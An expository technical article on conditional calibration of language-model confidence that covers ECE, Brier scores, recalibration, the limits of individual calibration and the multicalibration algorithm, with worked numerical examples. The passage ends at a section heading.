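# Conditional calibration: whether a model's confidence is right within topics, difficulty levels, languages and groups of people

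## Overall calibration and how it hides errors in groups

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the forecast events happen. A weather service is calibrated if rain falls on 30% of the days to which it gave a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a model that answers questions is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that newer neural networks were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, confidence and accuracy differed on average by about 5 percentage points for a five-layer network of an older design and by about 17 for a more accurate 110-layer network.

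Overall calibration figures pool all the answers in a test, so they can look perfect even when a model is overconfident on one kind of question and underconfident on another. Conditional calibration means that confidence matches accuracy within a topic, a difficulty level, a language or a group of people.

### Confidence, accuracy and the signed gap

A language model offers two main kinds of confidence. The first, token probability, comes from the way the model produces text. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each, conditional on the text before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. Because long answers then score low merely for being long, researchers often take the geometric mean over the answer's $T$ tokens:

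$$c = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)^{1/T}$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ the part of the answer already written. The second kind, stated confidence, is the number a model writes when the prompt asks how likely its answer is to be right.

The two can differ for the same answer, and token probability depends heavily on the surrounding prompt. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it, across five open models and four question sets. Average token probability was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. The same answers looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 model and question-set pairings with the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt. Any calibration result therefore needs to be reported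 with the kind of confidence measured and the prompt used.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. The signed gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, so it is positive when a model is overconfident and negative when it is underconfident. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, collected stated confidence from eleven models. Mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, a signed gap of +9 points. That average combines errors in both directions, because the models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law-school admission test, while nearly all of them were underconfident on science trivia and on reading questions from the SAT, the US college-entrance exam.

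### The reliability diagram, ECE and the Brier score

Guo and colleagues write perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1},$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. No finite test contains enough answers at every exact value of $p$, so analysts sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, for instance everything above 0.7 and up to 0.8. For each bin $B_m$ they compute the accuracy, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, and the mean confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$. A reliability diagram plots the first against the second. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, an overconfident model's fall below it and an underconfident model's rise above it. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a dramatic departure from the diagonal may rest on a handful of them.

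Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It takes the size of the gap in each bin and weights it by the bin's share of all $n$ answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) takes the absolute difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, so overconfidence at 90% cannot cancel underconfidence at 60%, which falls in a different bin. Within a single bin, opposite errors do offset each other, because ECE averages accuracy and confidence before taking the absolute value. ECE also depends on the number of bins and where their edges lie, and Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that these choices can change which of two methods ranks higher.

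The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The score is the sum of the squared calibration error and the variation in outcomes among answers with the same confidence (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024, *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*). One model can therefore have a better Brier score than another despite being worse calibrated, if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more sharply.

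Developers seldom publish even overall calibration results. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark scores but no calibration results.

### State capitals and academic citations

Detommaso and colleagues imagine a model that answers questions about the capitals of US states and supplies citations for theorems in functional analysis, a branch of mathematics. They point out that the model could be systematically underconfident about the capitals and overconfident about the citations, yet perfectly calibrated when all its answers are pooled.

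Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, all at 80% confidence. Half are about state capitals, and 475 of those 500 are right (95%). The other half are academic citations, and 325 of those 500 are right (65%). Overall, 800 of the 1,000 answers are right, so accuracy equals confidence in the only bin and the ECE is 0. Yet the model is underconfident by 15 points on capitals and overconfident by 15 points on citations. A reader who relies on the 80% figure will double-check capitals that hardly need it and trust citations even though more than a third of them are wrong.

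The pooled result also depends on the proportions. The table keeps the model's behavior on each topic fixed and changes only the questions.

| Questions | Accuracy | Signed gap (points) | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 capitals, 500 citations | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| Capitals only | 95% | −15 | 0.15 | 0.070 |
| Citations only | 65% | +15 | 0.15 | 0.250 |
| 900 capitals, 100 citations | 92% | −12 | 0.12 | 0.088 |
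| 100 capitals, 900 citations | 68% | +12 | 0.12 | 0.232 |

If $w$ is the share of questions about capitals, accuracy is $0.65 + 0.30w$ and the signed gap is $0.15 - 0.30w$, which is zero only at $w = 0.5$. A developer who tested the model on the even mix would report perfect calibration, but the same model would be 12 points overconfident at a university library where 90% of the questions were about citations. The Brier score is lower, and so better, for 900 capitals and 100 citations than for the even mix, even though only the even mix has perfect pooled calibration. This is because capitals are easy, and high confidence on questions the model mostly gets right earns a good Brier score whether or not the confidence is accurate.

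Calibration thus depends on both the model and the set of questions. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) prove this in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* by testing a calibrated model only on the questions it got wrong. Accuracy on that subset is zero in every bin, so any positive confidence counts as error. The proof is valid but has limited significance, because nobody can pick out the wrong answers in advance and every imperfect model fails on them. Dividing the questions by topic is more informative, because a user knows the topic before reading the answer and could act on a confidence that took it into account.

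The same arithmetic distorts comparisons between models. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a model has accuracy $a$ and gives every answer the same confidence $q$, its ECE is $|a - q|$ and its Brier score is $q^2 + a(1 - 2q)$. Two models that are both 100% confident in every answer therefore get different calibration scores only because one is more accurate. In tests on several families of language models, differences in accuracy between paired models correlated at −0.67 with differences in ECE. An overconfident model likewise looks better calibrated on easier questions.

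Pooling can hide opposite errors across the stages of a task as well as across topics. Lin and colleagues followed language models working as agents, which carry out a task over many steps, for up to 50 steps. Pooling the confidence readings from all steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the task.

### Why a constant confidence scores a perfect ECE

The model in the example gives every answer the same confidence, which happens to equal its average accuracy. Matta and colleagues show that anyone who knows a model's overall accuracy can get a perfect ECE this way, without looking at the questions. Let $\alpha$ be the model's accuracy on a test, and assign confidence $\alpha$ to every answer. All the answers fall in one bin, whose accuracy and mean confidence are both $\alpha$, so the ECE is $|\alpha - \alpha| = 0$.

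On the even mix, a constant confidence of 0.8 gets a Brier score of 0.160, while a model that gave 95% to capitals and 65% to citations would get a better score of 0.1375. Both have an ECE of zero. The difference in Brier score, 0.0225, is the square of the 15-point gap on each topic. This is an example of grouping loss, the increase in the score from giving the same confidence to inputs with different true probabilities. But you can't tell from a Brier score of 0.160 alone that 0.1375 was possible, because part of any Brier score comes from outcomes that no confidence could have predicted.

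ECE is still a valid measure, but a score of zero supports only some decisions. When all 1,000 answers have 80% confidence, a reader can expect 200 errors. But if the reader has time to check only half the answers, the confidences don't help in choosing which half. If the citations had 65% confidence and the other answers 95%, the reader would check the citations and find 175 of the 200 errors. The older statistical literature distinguishes "calibration", which is agreement with frequencies, from "refinement", which is how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones.

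In real models, too, calibration can improve while confidence gets worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Matta and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, with a version further trained on human preferences. They estimated confidence by sampling 16 answers to each question and counting how many agreed. The further training cut the calibration error (a root-mean-square measure related to ECE) from 0.365 to 0.325, but the chance that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 59% to 50%, no better than a coin flip. The comparison covers one pair of models and 200 questions per task, so it shows that this can happen but is little evidence of how common it is.

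Overall calibration can hide errors in groups even when a model's confidence varies. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, simulated 10,000 cases in three clusters, with confidence that varied from case to case. The true probabilities were higher than the confidence in one cluster, lower in another, and equal to it in the third. The pooled reliability diagram ran close to the diagonal, while the diagrams for the separate clusters showed large, systematic errors. Errors cancel in the pooled diagram when each level of confidence has similar numbers of overconfident and underconfident cases.

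### Why correcting the score alone cannot separate the topics

The usual remedy for miscalibration is recalibration, which adjusts confidence after training with the help of answers already marked right or wrong. Temperature scaling is the simplest method. A model computes a raw score, or logit, $z_k$ for each possible answer $k$ and converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by one number $T$:

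$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 spreads the probabilities out and lowers confidence, and a $T$ below 1 does the reverse. The analyst picks the $T$ that gives the marked answers the highest likelihood. Dividing the logits by $T$ doesn't change the ranking of the options, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same. Isotonic regression, which makes no assumption about logits, fits a step function from old confidence to new that never decreases, choosing the steps that minimize the squared difference from the outcomes. In tests by Guo and colleagues with the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, and isotonic regression reduced it to 5.0%.

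Neither method changes the confidence on the even mix of capitals and citations. Isotonic regression has one input value, 0.8, and maps it to the average outcome, which is also 0.8. For questions with two options, the best temperature is 1. If the marked answers come instead from the mix with 900 citations, both methods lower 80% to 68% (with two options, at a temperature of about 1.84). The gap for citations shrinks to +3 points, but the gap for capitals, where the model was already underconfident, widens from −15 to −27.

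No cleverer choice of function would help. Whatever new value $g$ replaces the 80%, the signed gap is $g - 0.95$ on capitals and $g - 0.65$ on citations, and these always differ by 30 points. Moving $g$ only decides which topic bears the error. (With more than two options, temperature scaling can treat two answers at 80% slightly differently, since it also uses the logits of the rejected options, but topic is still not among its inputs.)

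Fitting a temperature to marked answers from the wrong mix of questions can make a language model's calibration worse. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on multiple-choice questions from general-knowledge, science and medical exams. For a version of Llama 3.1, ECE was 0.178 with no correction, 0.022 with a temperature fitted to questions of the same kind, and 0.251 with one fitted to a general instruction-following dataset. The temperature from the general dataset also worsened calibration for a second model but improved it for the other two.

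Even with matching data, calibration can be good overall but uneven across parts of the data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar applied both methods to 48 pairings of a language model with a dataset. Both improved pooled calibration, but their effect was inconsistent across the regions where the models had been over- or underconfident, and they often worsened calibration on questions where it had been good.

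A correction that uses the topic as well as the score can raise confidence on capitals to 95% in the example and lower it on citations to 65%. Multicalibration generalizes this step by requiring calibration within many overlapping groups at once. To make the topic-based correction, the analyst needs enough marked answers about both capitals and citations, and has to know beforehand that these are the groups worth separating.

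## What data can verify: group, local and individual calibration

An analyst who has corrected a model's confidence separately for state capitals and academic citations can divide those groups further. Calibration may differ between citations of famous and obscure theorems, or between capitals of large and small states. Each split can reveal a gap between confidence and accuracy that was hidden in the larger group's average, but it also leaves fewer marked answers for measuring that gap. If the splitting continues until each group holds a single answer, that answer is either right or wrong, so it can't show whether a confidence of 70% was well calibrated.

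### From all inputs to a single one

Let $x$ be an input (a question and the model's answer), $f(x)$ the model's confidence in that answer, and $y$ the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not). Definitions of calibration differ in which inputs they pool before comparing confidence with accuracy.

| Calibration | Condition | Can a finite test check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | Among all inputs with confidence $p$, a share $p$ of the answers are right | Yes |
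| Group | The same holds within each named group | Yes, with enough marked answers in each group |
| Local | The same holds among inputs that resemble one another | Only for neighborhoods that contain many marked answers |
| Individual | $f(x) = P(Y=1 \mid X=x)$ for every single input | No, when each input has only one outcome |

Multicalibration, with its many overlapping groups, falls between group and individual calibration.

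Individual calibration implies all the other kinds, as long as the groups depend only on features of the input. Suppose the question is "What is the legal drinking age?" and the model answers "18". If 80% of the people who ask live where that is true, 80% is the right confidence given only the text, but it is far too high for the Americans among them.

Group calibration implies overall calibration when every input belongs to exactly one group. If 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right in every group, 80% of them are right overall. Overall calibration does not imply group calibration, as the example of capitals and citations showed. Local and group calibration do not imply each other. If similarity depends on subject matter, a question in Swahili is close to its English translation, and overconfidence in one language can cancel underconfidence in the other within every neighborhood.

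The strictness of local calibration depends on the size of the neighborhoods. In *Local Calibration* (2021), a similarity function sets the weight of each nearby input. If the function treats all inputs as equally similar, local calibration is the same as overall calibration. As the neighborhoods shrink, the worst local error approaches the worst error on any individual input.

### Why one outcome per input is not enough

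Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, describe two worlds with identical weather records. In the first, the probability of rain is 50% every day. In the second, God picked half of all days at random before the start of time, and it always rains on those days and never on the others. A forecaster who says 50% every day is individually calibrated in the first world and off by 50 percentage points every day in the second. Repeating a day could help tell the worlds apart, because only in the first could the outcome change, but each day happens only once.

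Detommaso and colleagues point out that once a question and a language model's answer are fixed, whether the answer is right may be fixed too, in which case its true probability of being right is 0 or 1. Asking the model again doesn't change this, because a new answer is a separate input and doesn't affect whether the first was right. An individually calibrated model would then have to give 100% confidence to every right answer and 0% to every wrong one, so a confidence of 80% would be wrong for any answer.

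*Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) proves a general version for outcomes on a continuous scale, such as a price. If a test that judges individual calibration from a finite set of outcomes ever passes a forecaster, there is another possible world in which the same forecaster is badly wrong on practically every input and the test passes it at least as often. The proof assumes that the chance of any exact input recurring is zero and that the forecaster always gives the same forecast for the same input. It follows that no training method can guarantee individual calibration either, because the guarantee would amount to such a test.

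### Intervals that more data cannot narrow

An analyst might settle for an interval that probably contains the true probability. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studied "distribution-free" intervals, which must contain the true probability for, say, 90% of new inputs, whatever process generated the data.

If every answer has an 80% chance of being right, the data look the same as if 80% of the answers were certain to be right and the rest certain to be wrong. The coverage guarantee of a distribution-free interval for the true probability must hold in both cases, and in the second the true probability is the outcome itself, 0 or 1. Barber proves that any such interval must therefore contain the outcome at the promised rate. With a true probability of 80% throughout and 90% coverage, Barber's formula gives an average width of at least 0.75,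 however many marked answers the analyst has. The minimum is much smaller near certainty, at about 0.10 if every answer has a 98% chance of being right.

Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, had already found a similar obstacle for intervals meant to contain a continuous outcome. A method that guarantees 90% coverage at every individual input under every distribution must produce infinitely long intervals wherever inputs do not recur. They instead divide the input space into cells and guarantee coverage within each cell, which is possible because many observations can fall into the same cell.

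Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, considered how to guarantee 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, without naming the groups. A crude method is to make the intervals so wide that they fail only 0.5% of the time overall. Even if all the failures fell in one group of 10%, that group's failure rate would be 5%. The paper proves that no method does essentially better. Useful guarantees become possible when the analyst restricts the groups in advance, for instance to patients who resemble one another.

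The usual workaround is to assume that similar inputs have similar probabilities, so that outcomes for neighboring inputs can substitute for repeated observations of the same input. Barber gives the typical error of a nearest-neighbor estimate under one such assumption as proportional to $n^{-1/(2+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of observations and $d$ is the number of features that describe an input. Halving the error therefore takes 8 times as much data with one feature and 4,096 times as much with ten, although less is needed if the inputs actually vary along only a few dimensions. Estimates based on weighted neighbors can also be noticeably biased in finite samples, according to *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (2025).

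### Randomized forecasts

Zhao and colleagues avoid their own impossibility result by making the forecaster random. For each input, the forecaster draws a random number $r$ between 0 and 1, and training pushes it to output a probability distribution in which the actual outcome sits at quantile $r$. If $r$ is 0.3, 30% of the forecast distribution should lie below the outcome. Because $r$ is random, the forecast median is too high half the time and too low half the time for every input, so no group gets forecasts that are always too high. One outcome per input is enough to check this, because the randomness comes from the forecaster, which can draw a new $r$ as often as needed.

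This is a weaker property than individual calibration as the table defines it. It disappears if someone averages several forecasts for the same input, and uninformative forecasts can have it. Zhao and colleagues therefore also reward forecasts that concentrate near the outcome. On data about crime rates in different communities, putting more weight on individual calibration improved calibration in the worst-calibrated groups but made the forecasts vaguer. Isotonic regression after training improved calibration on average but not in those groups.

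They also simulated a bank that used the forecasts to approve loans. The bank did worse with the randomized forecasts when customers applied at random and better when they applied strategically to exploit its mistakes. The method needs outcomes on a continuous scale, so it does not carry over directly to answers that are simply right or wrong.

### The reference-class problem

Philosophers and statisticians knew this difficulty as the problem of choosing a reference class long before machine learning. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) considers the risk that a man called Sam will die within 12 months. Sam's insurer can look up the death rate among people of the same age, sex and smoking habits, but also matching on diet or exercise gives a different rate. Matching on everything known about Sam leaves a class with one member. Two sensible classes can also give different risks even with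 unlimited data. For example, a student's risk of failing statistics could be the rate at which that student fails other exams, or the rate at which other students fail statistics.

The same ambiguity affects a model's answer to "What is the capital of Kentucky?". The question falls under US geography, short factual questions and questions in English, and the model's accuracy may differ among these classes.

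Dawid then starts instead from individual forecasts and asks how they must relate to frequencies in groups. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% passes a test of overall calibration but fails a test of the odd-numbered days alone. The strictest test checks every subset of days that someone could pick out using the information available to the forecaster. If two forecasters use the same information and both pass this test, their forecasts must get closer and closer together as the number of days grows without limit.

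That comes close to defining an individual risk, but it has serious limits. The agreement holds only in the long run, so changing the forecasts for any finite number of people would not affect it. No computable method can guarantee forecasts that pass. The result also depends on the information used. If one forecaster gives a group of people a 40% risk, a better-informed forecaster will give some of them a higher risk and others a lower one, with an average of 40%. Dawid writes that "objective" individual risks do not exist.

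Dawid suggests that in practice a forecaster may do better to use less information. If a tool sorts offenders into nine categories, its forecasts are cruder than a judgment based on everything known about the person, but anyone can test them by comparing the forecast for each category with the actual reoffending rate in that category.

### Testing two forecasters against each other

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein accept that data can't reveal individual probabilities, but they show that two forecasters who often disagree can't both be right, and that data can identify which one to correct.

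Suppose the forecasters differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on a share $\alpha$ of inputs. Sort those inputs by which forecaster gives the higher probability. At least one of the two resulting sets contains a share of $\alpha/2$ or more. On that set the forecasters' average predictions differ by more than $\varepsilon$, so the actual frequency must lie at least $\varepsilon/2$ away from one of them. If that forecaster's average is off by $\Delta$ and the set makes up a share $\mu$ of all inputs, shifting the forecasts on the set by $\Delta$ lowers the Brier score by exactly

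$$\mu\,\Delta^2 .$$

Each correction therefore lowers the Brier score by at least $\alpha\varepsilon^2/8$ (or half that, once Roth and colleagues round the corrections to a grid). The score cannot fall below zero, so the process must stop, and it stops only when the two forecasters disagree by more than $\varepsilon$ on less than a fraction $\alpha$ of inputs.

In the earlier even mix of capitals (95% right) and citations (65% right), forecaster A gives every answer 80%, while forecaster B gives capitals 80% and citations 60%. On citations, A is 15 points too high and B is 5 points too low, so the procedure lowers A's figure to 65%. This improves A's Brier score from 0.160 to 0.149. The forecasters now differ by 5 points on citations, which is within a tolerance of 10 points, so the procedure ends. Both still give capitals 80%, which is 15 points too low, but comparing them can't expose this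 error because they never disagreed about capitals. Roth and colleagues stress that the method guarantees agreement but not correct forecasts.

Reconciliation also leaves some people out. Roth and colleagues imagine Kasey, who belongs to the 1% of people on whom two reconciled models still differ. They can't say which forecast for Kasey is right, but because such cases are rare, an institution could send them to a panel of experts or use whichever forecast favors the person. Small remaining differences can matter too. If a reader checks every answer with confidence under 70%, forecasts of 69% and 71% lead to different actions. Du and colleagues have extended the procedure so that the forecasters also agree on the best action, according to *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025).

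The amount of data needed, which Roth and colleagues call remarkably small, is small in the sense that it doesn't depend on how complex the models are. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is $1/(\alpha^3\varepsilon^2)$, compared with $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ for estimating the average outcome in one group that makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population. For $\alpha = 0.05$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of 10 points, the formulas give 800,000 and 2,000. These are worst-case upper bounds, and the example above needed only one correction. Still, most sets of marked answers are too small for a guarantee that needs this much data.

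### How many marked answers a group needs

Checking a single named group is much cheaper. To estimate its signed gap to within a margin $m$ with 95% confidence, an analyst needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,a(1-a)}{m^2}$$

marked answers, where $a$ is the group's accuracy. With accuracy near 80% and a margin of 5 points, this is $3.84 \times 0.16 / 0.0025$, or 246 answers. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

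Checking calibration at each level of confidence takes many more answers. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, covers 57 subjects. Splitting each subject into ten confidence bins makes 570 cells, and at 246 answers per cell the analyst would need about 140,000 answers. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, or roughly 25 per cell if they were spread evenly. With an even spread, those questions would be almost exactly enough to estimate one signed gap per subject to within 5 points, but the smallest subjects have only about 100 questions each, which gives a margin of 8 points.

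Small groups also tend to look miscalibrated when they are not. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 25 answers at 80% confidence. On average 20 are right, but 18 or 22 would not be unusual, and either would look like an 8-point gap between confidence and accuracy. The expected absolute gap is 6.3 points.

| Marked answers in the group | 95% margin (points) | Average absolute gap under perfect calibration (points) |
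|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15.7 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 7.8 | 3.2 |
| 246 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

ECE adds up absolute gaps, so it turns this noise into apparent error. A perfectly calibrated model tested on 250 questions in a subject, with 25 in each of ten bins, would show an ECE of about 0.06. Ranking subjects by ECE will tend to make those with the fewest questions look among the worst calibrated, whatever the model's real calibration.

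### Separating miscalibration from noise

One remedy is to subtract the error that noise alone would produce. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that the ordinary estimate is biased upward by an amount that may differ between models, which can distort comparisons. For squared gaps, *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives the correction as $c(1-c)/(n-1)$ for a bin with mean confidence $c$ and $n$ answers. With 25 answers at 80% confidence, this is 0.0067, about what noise adds on average. An observed gap of 15 points, whose square is 0.0225, shrinks to about 12.6 points. A gap of 6 points gives a slightly negative result, which an analyst should read as no evidence of miscalibration. ECE has no such simple formula, so the analyst simulates new samples around the observed accuracies, measures how much the resampling inflates the ECE,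 and subtracts that amount.

A debiased estimate gives the likely size of a calibration error, but a statistical test is needed to decide whether chance could explain it. In experiments on image classifiers, *T-Cal* (2022) found no clear relation between a model's debiased error and whether it passed a set of binomial tests for calibration. To test one group, an analyst can simulate outcomes that follow the model's confidence exactly, making each 80% answer right with probability 0.8, and count how often the simulated gap between confidence and accuracy is at least as large as the real one.

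A permutation test checks whether calibration differs between groups. The analyst shuffles the group labels among answers with similar confidence, recalculates each group's gap between confidence and accuracy, and repeats this thousands of times. If the real gaps vary more between groups than the gaps in nearly all the shuffles, that is evidence that calibration differs by group. The test cannot show that the model is calibrated, because a model that is overconfident by 10 points in every group would show no difference between groups.

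*Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) avoids bins by using the Kuiper metric. It orders each group's answers by confidence, adds up the differences between outcome and confidence, and takes the largest total over any range of scores. It recommends groups of at least about ten so that the results aren't mostly noise. Even with ten perfectly calibrated answers at 80% confidence, though, the average absolute gap between accuracy and confidence is nearly 10 points. In the simulations of *Calibration of P-values for calibration and for deviation of a subpopulation* (2022), the Kuiper test's P-values were most accurate with 10,000 answers and least accurate with 100.

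An analyst who tests many groups also has to allow for the number of tests. If all 570 cells of the MMLU example were perfectly calibrated, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would still flag about 28 of them. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. A cell with 25 answers at 80% confidence would then need a gap of about 31 points to count as overconfident. It could never count as underconfident, because even a perfectly calibrated model would get all 25 answers right too often by chance. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups, so the analyst finds more real gaps but also flags a few spurious ones.

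Testing whole subjects instead of cells helps more than either correction. With 57 tests and 246 answers per subject, the Bonferroni threshold falls to about 8.5 points. Each subject would need about 710 marked answers for a 5-point gap to reach the threshold.

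## Multicalibration: definition, algorithm and guarantees

When a test finds a real gap in one subject, an analyst can shift the model's confidence on that subject, as in the example of capitals and citations. Separate shifts work if every answer belongs to exactly one group, but most answers belong to several. A question may be in Spanish and about high-school mathematics, and a shift that suits mathematics questions in general may be wrong for high-school ones. Multicalibration requires calibration in all these overlapping groups at once.

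### Unfairness inside a calibrated group

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017), published as *Multicalibration* in 2018, proposed multicalibration as a fairness standard for predictions about people. In one example, a bank predicts who will repay a mortgage. Members of a disadvantaged community repay less often on average, so the bank's returns increase more from better predictions about everyone else. An algorithm that maximizes those returns may therefore give the whole community the same low probability. If that probability equals the community's average repayment rate, the prediction is calibrated for the community, but its reliable borrowers lose their chance of a loan.

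Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require accuracy only for groups that a simple rule could have picked out before the outcomes were known, such as a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree. These rules need not mention race or sex. If one of them identifies the reliable borrowers, the bank's predictions for those borrowers have to be right on average. Requiring accuracy for every possible subgroup would amount to individual calibration, which no finite sample can verify. Once the outcomes are known, anyone can also assemble a group of people who did better than predicted, even if they were merely lucky.

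Multicalibration addresses errors that arise while an algorithm learns from data, but it does not repair unfair data. If a bank recorded only whether applicants belonged to a particular community, no rule could single out the reliable applicants. Calibration can also conflict with other fairness criteria, such as equal error rates.

### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

For language models the groups are properties of the question or the answer. Detommaso and colleagues give the example of a question that is both about mathematics and at high-school level. Let $G$ be a collection of such groups, which may overlap. For a group $g$, let $\mu(g)$ be its share of all inputs and $\Delta(g)$ its signed gap. The definitions below follow Roth, in *Uncertain*, a draft textbook on uncertainty estimation. A model is multiaccurate with tolerance $\alpha$ if

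$$\mu(g)\,\Delta(g)^2 \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } g \in G.$$

Multiaccuracy requires only that the average prediction in each group be right. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a group in which everyone has a 50% chance of the outcome, and a predictor that gives half of them 100% and the other half 0%. The average is right, so the predictor satisfies multiaccuracy for that group, even though it gives different predictions to people with the same chance.

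Multicalibration rules this out by splitting each group by confidence level. Let $\mu(g,v)$ be the share of all inputs that are in group $g$ and have confidence $v$, and let $\Delta(g,v)$ be the signed gap among them. A model is multicalibrated with tolerance $\alpha$ if

$$\sum_v \mu(g,v)\,\Delta(g,v)^2 \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } g \in G.$$

Each combination of a group and a confidence level is a cell. The sum runs over the group's cells, and each term is the squared gap in a cell multiplied by the cell's share of the data. A multicalibrated model is also multiaccurate with the same tolerance, because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares.

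Dividing both sides by $\mu(g)$ shows that the average squared gap within a group is at most $\alpha/\mu(g)$. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the typical (root-mean-square) gap can be at most 4.5 points in a group with half the inputs, 10 points in a group with 10%, and 32 points in a group with 1%. The condition is looser for small groups because they contain fewer marked answers. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead apply the same tolerance to every group but exclude groups below a minimum size.

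The choice of groups determines how strict multicalibration is. If the only group is the whole population, a model that always reports its overall accuracy as its confidence satisfies the definition. If every possible subset of inputs counts as a group and $\alpha$ is zero, only the true probabilities satisfy it.

### The algorithm

The algorithm needs a set of marked answers, a list of groups and a tolerance $\alpha$. In Roth's version it runs as follows.

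1. Round every confidence to the nearest multiple of $\alpha$.
2. For every group and every confidence level, compute the cell's share of the data, its signed gap and the product $\mu(g,v)\,\Delta(g,v)^2$.
3. If the products add up to no more than $\alpha$ in every group, stop.
4. Otherwise take the cell with the largest product and replace its confidence with its accuracy, rounded to a multiple of $\alpha$.
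5. Return to step 2.

The result is the original model plus an ordered list of shifts. To score a new answer, the analyst rounds the model's confidence and goes down the list, applying each shift whose group includes the answer and whose confidence level matches the answer's current confidence.

### What happens when groups overlap

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, all at 70% confidence. Of these, 500 are about mathematics, 500 are at high-school level, and 200 are both. The model is right 70% of the time except on advanced mathematics, where it is right only 45% of the time. The table shows the algorithm running on these answers with $\alpha = 0.001$.

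| Answers | Number | Accuracy | Starting confidence | After shift 1 | After shift 2 | After shift 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | 200 | 70% | 70% | 55% | 70% | 70% |
| Advanced mathematics | 300 | 45% | 70% | 55% | 55% | 45% |
| Other high-school subjects | 300 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Other advanced subjects | 200 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Brier score | | | 0.2400 | 0.2288 | 0.2243 | 0.2213 |

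At the start, the high-school group is perfectly calibrated, but only 55% of all mathematics answers are right, 15 points below their average confidence. The first shift lowers the confidence of every mathematics answer to 55%. This calibrates mathematics but not the high-school group, whose 200 mathematics answers are now 15 points underconfident. The second shift raises those 200 back to 70%. Mathematics is then miscalibrated again, because the answers left at 55% are the advanced ones, and only 45% of them are right. The third shift lowers these to 45%, after which both groups are calibrated.

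With a tolerance of 0.01, the algorithm would have stopped after the first shift. The high-school group's total would have been 0.0045, which is within the tolerance, but the model would have been 15 points underconfident on 200 answers whose confidence was exactly right at the start. A loose tolerance can therefore make the model's confidence less accurate on some answers.

Multiaccuracy is easier to reach. Adding one fixed amount to the confidence of all mathematics answers and another to that of all high-school answers gives the same result in either order, so a single regression can find both amounts by minimizing the Brier score. Roth proves that this regression makes the signed gap zero in every group on the data used to fit it. In the example, the amounts are −17.9 points for mathematics and +7.1 points for high school. Average confidence then matches accuracy in both groups, at 55%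 and 70%. But average confidence is 59.3% in high-school mathematics, nearly 11 points too low, and 77.1% in the other high-school subjects, about 7 points too high. The Brier score is 0.2266, better than at the start but worse than after the third shift.

### Why the shifts come to an end

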